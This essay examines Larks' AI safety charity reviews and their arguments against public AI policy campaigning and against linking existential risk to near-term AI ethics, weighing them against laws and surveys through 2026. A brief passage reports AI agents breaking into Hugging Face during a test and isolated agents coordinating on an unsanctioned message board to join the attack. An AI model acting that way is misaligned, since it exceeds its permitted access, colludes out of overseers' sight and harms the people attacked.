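# Larks on politics and loss of focus in AI safety organizations

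## Larks' charity reviews and where they discuss politics

Larks is the pseudonym of a writer with a background in institutional investment who compared AI safety charities once a year from 2016 to 2021. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The charities Larks compared work mainly on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Larks posted the reviews, eventually titled "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong is a group blog about human reasoning that has hosted arguments about AI risk since long before the subject became popular.

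Larks' reviews are long documents about where to give money, and very little of their text is about politics. Larks argued in a few paragraphs that campaigning for AI policy could backfire, and in a few more that the field should not tie existential risk to near-term AI issues, such as algorithmic bias, privacy, job losses and self-driving car accidents. Larks commented on political parties even less often.

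### Who the reviews were for and how they worked

Larks wrote for donors who could not read all the research themselves. In 2016 these donors could find assessments of individual organizations but no comparison between them. Larks offered to do for AI safety roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and compared the job to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for potential investors.

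For each review, Larks read what each group had published over twelve months (December 2020 to November 2021 for the last one) and compared its value with the group's budget to get a rough sense of average cost-effectiveness. Larks then divided the group's cash and promised grants by its budget for the coming year to see how urgently it needed money. In 2021 AI Impacts, a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, had around $340,000 and planned to spend around $650,000, so it could last about half a year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had around $11 million and planned to spend $1.75 million, enough for more than six years. Larks was unsympathetic to charities that wanted much more than 18 months' spending in reserve, partly because a charity with large reserves no longer has to convince donors of its value.

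AI safety research is hard to value because nobody can directly measure how far a paper lowers the chance of extinction, whereas GiveWell can estimate years of life saved and an investor can count profits. Larks admitted this in the first review and fell back on judgment, asking how much a paper adds and whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Larks relied mostly on public material and a few emailed questions, and showed organizations drafts of the parts about them. This approach lets readers check the work and makes it less likely to favor the reviewer's friends, but it misses whatever the field discusses in private.

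Judging organizations by their published work is also difficult when they keep research secret. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for mathematical work on AI safety, announced that it would keep most new results internal by default. Larks could not tell from outside whether the researchers were doing vital secret work or had simply failed to produce anything, and wrote, "I find this very awkward to deal with." Young organizations were also at a disadvantage because they had no record to judge. Larks thought this was right, because people who know a new group well should fund it first, as with start-ups before they go public.

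Larks gave papers much more weight than outreach, partly because papers are easier to measure. When interest in AI safety rises, it is hard to tell whose outreach caused it. Larks also believed that progress "has to come by persuading AI researchers", which meant good technical work rather than popular or political campaigns. Because the reviews reflected this view, a group that spent its year lobbying would have done poorly in them even if the lobbying had worked, so a poor review is weak evidence against political work.

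Larks' reviews relied on a theory of change, an account of how an activity is supposed to produce its intended result. Larks called this theory the research flywheel. In it, someone identifies an interesting safety problem, which draws new people into the field. Someone then solves the problem, which gives the field credibility and prestige and draws in more people, who look for the next problem.

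At the start of 2018, the EA Newsletter described the first review as the most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history. (It called the post the "2017 version" because Larks had put 2017 in the title, although the review was published in December 2016.) One LessWrong user told Larks that they had never cared about where to give, but used the reviews to catch up on research and sent beginners to them for a reading list. A later survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, includes the reviews in its list of earlier overviews.

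It is harder to establish whether the reviews influenced much giving. Larks later recalled that some donors had reported benefiting from them, usually without giving a figure. Larks also recalled that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had once mentioned the series, but knew of nothing he had done as a result.

### The conflict-of-interest notice

Larks used to be strict about conflicts of interest. In 2016, Larks found the disclosures in a recent assessment of MIRI by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, "painful to read". Larks thought analysts should not live with the people they assess or date their coworkers. Larks' own disclosures were modest by comparison. The 2020 list was an old summer fellowship at MIRI, a little volunteering, and some contract work Larks' wife had done for Open Philanthropy.

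In 2021 a blanket notice took the place of the list. Larks now had a large number of conflicts, could not disclose all of them because of another ethical constraint, and told readers to assume a possible conflict over every organization in the review. Next to that year's donation decision Larks repeated the warning and asked readers not to treat the decision as a recommendation. (Larks printed these decisions in a simple letter-substitution code every year, so that readers would reach their own conclusions first.)

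The notice is a reason to trust the 2021 comments on particular organizations less, including those on their political connections. It matters much less for the general argument about policy, which Larks had been publishing in nearly the same words since 2016.

### Where politics comes up

Larks mostly used the word "politics" to mean government policy. In 2019 and 2020, Larks gave the tag "Politics" to papers about technical standards, contract law and antitrust, and in 2021 tagged similar papers "Policy" instead. Being partisan, by contrast, means having ties to a single party or its supporters, so an organization can campaign for a law without being partisan.

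The passage headed "Politics" is about policy in this sense. It is in the methodological notes, which Larks advised most readers to dip into rather than read straight through. Larks had the impression that officials consult outside experts and lobbyists when they make policy on technical matters, and that useful AI policy therefore has to wait until leading machine-learning researchers agree. Pushing for policy directly might make that agreement harder to reach.

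Larks also discusses politics elsewhere in the notes. In the notes on near-term AI issues, Larks calls concerns about algorithmic bias "essentially political" and doubts that the field gains by taking them on. In the notes on the San Francisco Bay Area, home to much of the field, Larks describes the region as "dysfunctional both politically and socially" and criticizes its expense, its social scene, and funders who favor projects close to home. Larks does not accuse the organizations there of partisanship.

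Larks' most direct statement about politics appears under a different heading, in the notes on the research flywheel. In a paragraph added there in 2021, Larks hoped that more and more AI researchers would voluntarily adopt safer techniques. Larks wrote that this theory of change "does not operate via politicians, governments or voters," then conceded that it has weak spots and gave China as an example.

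Larks discussed parties and ideologies almost entirely in entries on individual organizations and papers. Larks objected in 2016 to partisanship among executives at the Centre for Effective Altruism, noticed an author's left-wing views in a paper in 2017, and mentioned a Washington think tank's connections to the Democratic Party in 2021. Larks also complained in these entries about loss of focus, meaning an organization's move away from existential risk towards other causes, but usually without mentioning politics.

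The first review contains one partial exception. Under the heading "Professionalism & Reputational Risks", Larks wrote that the public does not separate leaders' private statements from their organizations' positions, so organizations should consider policies to stop senior staff from airing controversial political opinions on Facebook. Larks approvingly quoted Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the field, who tries to avoid heated political debates because joining them would interfere with reducing existential risk. The advice was about reputation and covered mainstream opinions as well as extreme ones. By 2017 it had been reduced to a reminder that employees' personal conduct reflects on their employers, and in 2018 it disappeared from the methodological notes.

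In the Politics section, Larks concludes that appeals to the public for AI policy probably do more harm than good on average ("policy outreach to the general population is probably negative in expectation"). Larks does not warn donors away from partisan organizations there, names no party or ideology, and sets no rule against donating to groups that do policy work. Larks also does not object to every attempt to influence a government. The 2021 review praises a set of recommendations to the British government on extreme risks and credits it with a more realistic theory of change than many earlier policy papers.

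### How the Politics section changed

Larks has made this argument since the start of the series, but added the heading later. In 2016 Larks began with the case for the other side. AI risk looks like a negative externality, a cost that developers impose on everybody else, and the standard economic remedies are to tax the activity or settle who is liable for the damage. Because extinction cannot be undone, outright regulation might be justified. Larks then wrote, "However, I now think this is a mistake." The "now" suggests that Larks had once found the economic case persuasive. Anyone who started with a later review would not know this, because Larks cut the opening after a year.

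| Review | Where the passage stands | What Larks changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Under "Public Policy / Public Outreach" | First version, with the economic case for regulation |
| 2017 | In the introduction, without a heading | Cut the economic case |
| 2018 | Under "Politics" for the first time | Added a blog post as further reading |
| 2019 | Under "Politics" | Widened the claim about how governments make policy |
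| 2020 | Under "Politics" | Added the cost of nuclear safety rules |
| 2021 | Under "Politics" | Nothing |

Before 2019, Larks claimed only that experts and lobbyists shape policy on technical subjects, and explicitly excluded issues on which the general population holds strong views. From 2019, Larks extended the claim to "most subjects, especially those that are more technical than emotional" and dropped the explicit exception. That exception would matter a great deal if voters ever became angry about AI.

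Larks' use of nuclear power as an example also changed. In the early versions it appears twice, first as something people opposed out of ignorance and then as the only case Larks could think of where scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety rules. Larks' explanation was that many of the people who first raised the alarm had been scientists themselves. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that regulation can win over experts if experts start it. In 2020 Larks added that the same rules had basically ended progress in nuclear power, which did great harm to the climate. This suggests that even regulation scientists accept might do more harm than good, which is a stronger claim than the original one about alienating researchers.

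The wording is identical in 2020 and 2021. Larks said that much of the methodology carried over from year to year, so the repetition does not show that Larks reconsidered the question.

### The end of the series

Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, announced on August 30 that the 2021 review was the last, and did not cite politics as a reason. The reviews took a great deal of time, Larks was busy, and conflicts of interest had accumulated. Larks had also started the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

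The remaining reason was that large donors had arrived, chiefly Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When a small donor gives to a big organization that these funders already support, the gift mostly frees up the funders' own money, so it hardly matters which such organization the donor picks. If the funders have looked at a big organization and rejected it, a small donor who disagrees is quite likely wrong. If the organization is too small for the funders to have heard of, Larks probably could not help either.

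Nuño Sempere, who had published evaluations of several of the same organizations, disagreed. He replied that the reviews could now do good by changing the large funders' minds, and suggested that Larks get a research assistant. Larks had advertised for one in the final review. Larks' argument also relied on FTX's money, and FTX went bankrupt less than three months later.

In 2023, a writer signing as Gavin published, with collaborators, a long index of AI safety research projects. They said that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations. They left out governance and advocacy, reasoning that such work gets attention by its nature.

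## The case against campaigning for AI policy

Larks argues that campaigning to the public for AI policy probably does more harm than good. Officials rely on experts for technical policy, so Larks expects nothing useful to pass without broad consensus among leading machine-learning researchers. Campaigning delays that consensus, on this view, because researchers will see the campaigners as enemies of technology. Larks made the argument in fewer than 300 words and never expanded it.

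Larks also thought that researchers who see safety law as a nuisance to evade would be harder to persuade to take extra precautions voluntarily, and that the law might not work anyway. A successful campaign could then reduce voluntary caution in the field without bringing any benefit.

Larks does not say how long researchers might take to agree. If they need twenty years and dangerous AI arrives in ten, waiting for agreement means having no policy when it arrives. The argument also shifts slightly, from a worry that people who press governments to regulate AI research will look adversarial to a conclusion about outreach to the public. Somebody who quietly helps an official write a reporting rule is not obviously pressing the government or doing public outreach.

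Larks' recommended further reading was probably a blog post about a public debate between AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Ben Pace. In *LW4EA some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy*, Ngo recalled that he was optimistic about AI policy careers and Pace was pessimistic, and that they did not come close to finding the crux of their disagreement during the event. A commenter on the original post, *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, explained that lobbyists connect lawmakers to experts, and spend money and effort on becoming the people both groups know to call. This fits Larks' picture of how technical policy gets made, but it is a reason to start early, since an organization needs those connections before an issue comes up.

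### GM foods, climate change and nuclear power

Larks feared that people would mistake AI safety campaigners for ignorant opponents of progress, as with campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food. In 2014 Pew Research Center surveys, 88% of American scientists thought GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Public pressure can still produce restrictive policy against expert opinion, as when the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Larks could fairly answer that this was not useful policy. AI also differs because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, have raised the alarm themselves, which makes a campaign harder to dismiss as technophobia.

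Larks used climate change as an example of an us-versus-them conflict to avoid, but it fits the argument badly because climate campaigners did not alienate climate scientists. Those scientists have agreed for decades that humans are warming the planet, yet the United States still has no national carbon tax or cap on emissions. This doesn't refute Larks, who claimed only that consensus is necessary, but it does make waiting for consensus less attractive, because the field could spend years winning over researchers and still lose in Congress.

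Commenting on the 2019 review in a personal capacity, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute disputed Larks' claim that scientists were fairly happy with nuclear safety rules. Baum, whose father was an engineer in the nuclear industry, said many of the industry's scientists and engineers resent the rules, because people overestimate the harm from radiation and so hold nuclear power to a much higher standard than fossil fuels. Larks used the example again the next year.

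Baum suggested recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, as a better example. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some of these experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on precautions, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. This strongly supports Larks' view, because the experts asked for restraint before the government issued rules. But politicians also got involved, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments in 1976 and passed its own ordinance in 1977. Many scientists disliked the ordinance, but it did not ruin the field or turn biologists against safety, and Cambridge later became one of the world's centers of biotechnology.

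### The research flywheel as the alternative

Larks' alternative was the research flywheel, which would draw more people into safety research. In a paragraph added in 2021, Larks first explained how this would change what AI companies do. As more researchers came to care about safety, companies would choose to adopt safer techniques because their workers, managers and specialist investors wanted them to.

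This should work well for precautions that require little sacrifice. But a company that gives up months of progress for safety can lose its market to one that does not, and its staff's good intentions may not last under that pressure. Larks had described this problem in 2016, in the economic case for regulation, and then cut it.

Larks named China as a weak spot but didn't explain why. Presumably, a research community centered on the Bay Area and Britain can reach few of the workers and investors of Chinese companies. American state laws also have little effect in China, so this is a better argument for diplomacy than for campaigning at home.

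The most detailed criticism came from Alex Flint, in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*. Flint was impressed that anybody had stated a theory of success clearly enough to criticize, but he called the theory "completely wrong". He objected to growth, arguing that adding researchers makes deep work harder by default, much as adding code to a program or employees to a company does. His reason was that most people find it very difficult to ignore the mess around them. He accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to aim for depth and treat growth as an unfortunate by-product.

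A commenter replied that the company analogy was misleading, because researchers can ignore each other's papers but coworkers can't ignore each other, and that pressure to publish does more to prevent deep work. The commenter worried more about people who join because AI safety has become interesting and respectable, and who might divert the whole field. Flint then narrowed his claim, saying he was happy to help anyone who wanted to contribute but objected to drawing people in with credibility and prestige, which Larks' model relies on. None of this supports campaigning, though, since Flint wanted better research and a public campaign would presumably bring in even more noise.

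### The policy work Larks liked

In 2021, Larks praised the recommendations to the British government in *Future Proof*, a report by Toby Ord and colleagues. They included appointing a chief risk officer and keeping AI away from the control of nuclear weapons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the report. It is a London think tank that connects existential risk researchers with the government, and Larks had the impression that its staff were unusually skilful at this.

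Earlier, in 2020, Nick Bostrom and colleagues asked a parliamentary committee to focus Britain's planned research agency on existential risks. Larks thought this was worthwhile but a big ask, and worried that the chance was lost when Dominic Cummings, the adviser behind the agency, left government. In the comments on the 2018 review, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, described helping a group of students set up a parliamentary group on future generations. The idea had come from a paper they were still finishing.

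All of these people were talking to officials and legislators, not trying to stir up voters. Flint drew this distinction more clearly than Larks did. He agreed that broad outreach on AI policy was probably harmful "at this point", because it could set AI researchers against the field, but he thought engaging directly with policymakers was helpful. He also saw little reason to publish policy papers, since they would mainly be useful for broad outreach.

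Baum pointed out in a 2019 comment that much AI policy doesn't restrict anyone. Governments also harmonize standards, coordinate, and set directions for research, and he saw no reason for researchers to resent that. He thought insiders could have a lot of influence for as long as voters weren't thinking about AI. He also agreed with Larks that anyone doing policy outreach has to consider how AI researchers will react.

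A LessWrong commenter on the 2021 review complained of "way, way too little research" on what governments should do over the medium to long term. By the commenter's count, roughly 90% of the papers were about making a single AI safe, and hardly any were about policies to lower the risk of an AI takeover. The commenter was asking for research rather than a campaign, and thought that very few government actions would help and that simply banning advanced AI probably wouldn't. Still, Larks had no good answer to the complaint, and if a consensus ever forms, someone will need to know which policies to ask for.

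### Did campaigning divide the experts?

Expert consensus seemed far off in 2021. That year, Larks reviewed a survey of machine-learning researchers and was disappointed that they were less worried than the general public about giving AI the right values.

Larks' theory predicts that experts will agree there is a problem long before they agree on a restriction, and two public letters from 2023 roughly fit that prediction. In March the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Bengio signed it, other prominent researchers attacked it, and no leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.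 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no policy, which is probably why so many people could sign it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, compared with 49% in 2016 and 69% in 2022. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They were split on whether AI progress should be faster or slower. In a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until full safety and control mechanisms exist.

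Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, when the field was mostly doing what Larks recommended, and then barely moved in the year of the two letters. So the letters seem not to have caused the backlash Larks feared, at least within a few months, and seem not to have persuaded many researchers either. (The samples differ from year to year, so small changes mean little. All of these surveys also predate the events of 2026.)

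California's SB 1047 is the best single example in support of Larks's argument. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face liability for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who are about equally eminent, opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

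Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, including Li, who had opposed SB 1047. They recommended more transparency, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law along those lines. SB 53 looks very much like technical policy made in consultation with experts, and it passed once the experts were closer to agreement. But Newsom convened the group because of SB 1047, so without a campaign for a bill that divided the experts, there might have been no process for bringing them together.

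### The laws and bills so far

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the three state laws that followed. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) covers the White House accord, which six companies are now carrying out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) covers the proposals in Congress.

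| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
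| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress; none is law | A federal regulator, evaluations, power to block dangerous models |

It is difficult to tell how much of this campaigners caused. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and AI has improved so quickly since then that politicians would have taken an interest anyway. But the incidents of 2026 cannot explain the California and New York laws, which the states' governors signed in 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill must have been largely written by then.

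It is harder to tell what caused the accord and the federal proposals, because they came after the break-in and the other incidents of that summer. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* advises drafting regulation that has no chance today and keeping it ready for when an AI incident raises political interest. If policy works this way, the timing of a law depends largely on incidents, and advocates have a lot of influence over its content. That would make preparation valuable even if public campaigning achieves little by itself. It also undermines the idea that nothing can happen until researchers agree, since a frightening enough incident could make politicians act first. Baum's condition no longer holds either. Voters weren't thinking about AI in 2019, but by late 2026 it had the attention of the president and Congress.

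### Are the new laws useful?

Larks never defined "useful" policy, but applied a fairly clear standard in practice. One example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Larks was unenthusiastic about it in 2020, mainly because it would do little to reduce existential risk.

By that standard the state laws are modest. They mostly require companies to publish and report information, and they do not stop anyone from training or releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but a duty to publish a safety framework was never likely to prevent it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined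 the attack.

Disclosure could still matter indirectly. Once companies have to report incidents, researchers who disagree about the danger can argue about actual cases, and audits would give them more information. Policy would then come before consensus and help produce it, the reverse of Larks' order. There is little evidence for this yet, as the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect.

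The federal proposals are stronger. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Either might count as useful on Larks' terms, but Congress has passed neither. The White House accord is voluntary. So nothing passed in the United States clearly contradicts the claim that useful policy has to wait for expert consensus. The claim is also hard to disprove, because anyone who believes it can call a weak law useless and treat a strong one as evidence that the experts agreed.

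### MIRI and the problem of time

MIRI once followed almost exactly the strategy Larks favored, but it later took up the kind of campaigning Larks most clearly advised against. In January 2024 it announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

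Some donors have changed their minds for the same reason. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) gives a disturbingly high chance that alignment research will not be finished when superintelligent AI arrives, and favors advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* lists talking to policymakers and writing legislation on existential risk among its top four project ideas. Larks could accept both, since *Future Proof* represents the same sort of work.

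Much of the disagreement with MIRI is therefore about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Larks' argument is strongest if researchers have decades to persuade each other and a clumsy campaign could spoil that. If advanced AI is a few years away, a campaign has less to spoil, and even a small chance of a strong law could be worth some hostility from researchers. But short timelines do not make campaigns succeed, and no government has agreed to the international halt MIRI has asked for.

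## The case against tying existential risk to near-term AI ethics

Some people hope to interest the public and politicians in extinction risk by starting with more familiar issues, such as biased algorithms or self-driving cars. Larks thought this was a mistake too. In four short paragraphs of the 2020 and 2021 reviews, Larks claimed that many near-term concerns are mistaken or "essentially political". Larks thought that using them to introduce existential risk was somewhat disingenuous and likely to put off people who can see their flaws. Larks added that laws resulting from these concerns can do harm, and that organizations can use talk of AI ethics to deflect worries about extinction.

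One of these claims can be false while others are true. Fears of job losses could be justified and still be a poor introduction to extinction risk, and a privacy law could do harm even if the problem it addresses is real.

### How the argument softened

In 2020 Larks called this way of introducing people to existential risk "a bad idea". In 2021 Larks dropped those words and conceded that near-term work could also create AI governance institutions that are useful later. Larks added that the approach "risks attracting grifters", but did not say who they were.

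In 2020 Larks described deflection as an "immune response" that spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. In 2021 Larks compared it to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtue instead of changing much. Both times, Larks presented the idea as somebody else's interesting speculation.

The concession about institutions is probably the best argument for the other side, and Larks never really answered it. Grifters and disappointed skeptics are drawbacks, but the benefits of a regulator with staff and legal powers could outweigh them. A commenter on the 2020 review raised a similar point, citing a count of more than 70 sets of AI principles and asking whether the review would be more complete if it covered ethics guidelines such as those of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Larks judged work by its effect on existential risk and would have rated most of these guidelines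 poorly, but a standards body that already has engineers' attention might be useful later.

### Are the concerns mistaken?

Larks thought that self-driving cars risked only local tragedies, unless somebody hacked them all at once, and that their makers already had good reasons to prevent crashes. This seems right as far as extinction is concerned.

Algorithmic bias is a harder case. Larks recommended a presentation instead of explaining why the topic was political, but there is a mathematical reason to partly agree. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score conflict. If a score predicts who will commit another crime, people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score should also be the same in each group among people who reoffend, and among those who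 do not. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, so somebody has to make a political choice between them.

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, saw this difficulty as a reason to do the research. He scored fairness research 6 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, below interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their decisions) at 8 and above research on preventing harmful side effects at 4. Fairness research gives programmers practice at encoding a value that serves a whole society and that people disagree about. Critch also hoped it would make them more sensitive to unfair uses of power, such as putting all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. The scores are his personal judgments, and he acknowledged that most fairness research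 had not been done with existential safety in mind.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, which undermines a strict separation between near-term ethics and existential risk. But the paper proposes mechanisms and leaves estimating their likelihood to later work, so a donor cannot tell from it whether reducing bias does more for humanity's survival than the technical research Larks preferred.

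### Job losses

Larks thought fears of unemployment were exaggerated, as they have been for most of history, because new jobs would appear. This would hold at least until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, "at which point we have bigger concerns".

The 2026 studies mostly support Larks on total employment, but they show worse outcomes for people starting their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that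 total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

But exposure to AI does not prove that AI caused the fall. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. Call centers are a clearer case of decline. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

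None of this is mass unemployment, so calling the worry about jobs "exaggerated" is still defensible. But it would now be odd to treat that worry as an obvious error that discredits the whole field. Larks' exception for AGI also matters much more than it did in 2021, because AI can now do many tasks that take a skilled worker a day.

### Is there really a divide?

Larks' argument assumes that near-term and long-term concerns are distinct. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted to replace that division with four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. For example, a researcher might study whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent, which combines current technology with distant effects.

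Their main example of the confusion was a dispute between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularize the idea that superintelligence is dangerous. Etzioni cited a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

Larks made the good objection that this example weakens the paper's own case, since anybody who had classed Bostrom as "long-term" would not have expected him to think superintelligence was imminent. Larks also thought everyone would agree that the inequality example belonged with the short-term issues, and that the purpose of any grouping is to summarize. That was reasonable in 2020, but the labels no longer work well. A person who expects dangerous AI within three years has a near-term concern in the ordinary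 sense, and differs from a person worried about biased hiring software mainly over how extreme the harm could be. Unlike the old labels, Prunkl and Whittlestone's fourth question captures this difference.

### Working together without agreeing

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two camps cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who cannot settle why something is right still agree on what to do. This makes sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, because its drafters did not need a common theory of where rights come from.

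Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a quarreling field as a set of interest groups. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology, where a bitter public debate in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two of the field's best-known scientists, reduced the subject to a caricature. Their hopeful example was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them. But those scientists largely agreed on why the missile systems were dangerous, so the case is better evidence for the value of expert consensus, which Larks also wanted, than for the value of cooperation without it.

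Larks summarized the proposal in 2021 without giving a verdict. The proposal addresses the charge of being disingenuous, because each side can be open about its reasons. A person worried about extinction can support a rule that chatbots must identify themselves and say openly that it is a small first step. The proposal does less to address Larks' other worry, that association with weak arguments puts off capable people. That would seriously harm the research flywheel, which depends on such people joining.

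In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* (2020), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar case for restricting autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human deciding to. He described governing these weapons as practice for governing AGI, because both involve arms races, secrecy, and rival governments that would have to cooperate. Bodies such as the OECD leave military questions out of their AI work to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. Aguirre thought restricting autonomous weapons would be the easiest success available, because they are unpopular with both the public and AI researchers.

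This argument is not disingenuous either, because Aguirre thought the weapons could be catastrophic in themselves. He estimated that small armed drones might kill for about $400 per death, and that even a modest increase in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh the soldiers' lives the weapons saved. The dry run has gone poorly, though, as governments began discussing the weapons at the United Nations in 2014 and had not agreed on a binding treaty by the end of 2025. If this was the easy case, a treaty on AGI looks very hard to reach.

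Larks did not always object to moving from near-term problems to existential ones. In the 2020 review, Larks praised Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, which starts with short-term worries, for connecting them well to the larger dangers. Larks therefore seems to have objected more to bad near-term arguments than to discussing near-term problems first. As evidence that bad arguments do damage, Larks cited only one paper, which rejected a precautionary approach to AI after rebutting weak claims about unemployment.

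### GDPR and HIPAA

Larks's examples of harmful rules were GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and HIPAA (an American law that protects medical records). Larks said they had made many good things harder, including "our ability to track the pandemic".

HIPAA is a poor example because Congress passed it in 1996, long before anyone was lobbying about AI ethics, and because it allows hospitals to give patient information to public health authorities to control disease. GDPR is a better example. In June 2020 Norway's data protection authority moved to stop the national contact-tracing app because it collected too much location data, and the health institute suspended it. There is also evidence of economic harm. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones entered. Some of the lost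 apps presumably had little value, and the estimate does not count what people gained in privacy.

Critch nevertheless called GDPR "a very good step". He knew it was far from perfect, but valued it for establishing that the public can bargain with technology companies over data. Larks found this credulous, and thought he was supporting regulation whether or not it was good.

The researcher Daniel Filan made the same objection at greater length in the comments. He argued that regulation often ends up favoring established companies over newcomers, and that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe. He accepted that giving outsiders some power over AI companies probably helps existential safety, since nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's technology. Critch replied that GDPR had started a process, and that governments would later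 need to restrict what AI systems do with data, such as using it to manipulate people. Whether this was credulous depends on whether governments improve on their first attempts.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act is a good test of this, because it began as a law about near-term harms. Larks described the draft in 2021. It concentrated on uses the EU considered high-risk, such as biometrics, utilities and vetting people, and explicitly exempted AGI systems outside those uses. Larks thought much of DeepMind's work would be triply exempt, because Britain had left the EU, the work had not reached the market, and AGI was not the law's focus. (Leaving the EU would not have helped much, since the draft also covered foreign companies that sold AI there.)

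Larks accepted that the Act's institutions could in theory support AGI regulation later, but doubted they would, because the EU often fails to amend flawed regulations and political attention might move elsewhere.

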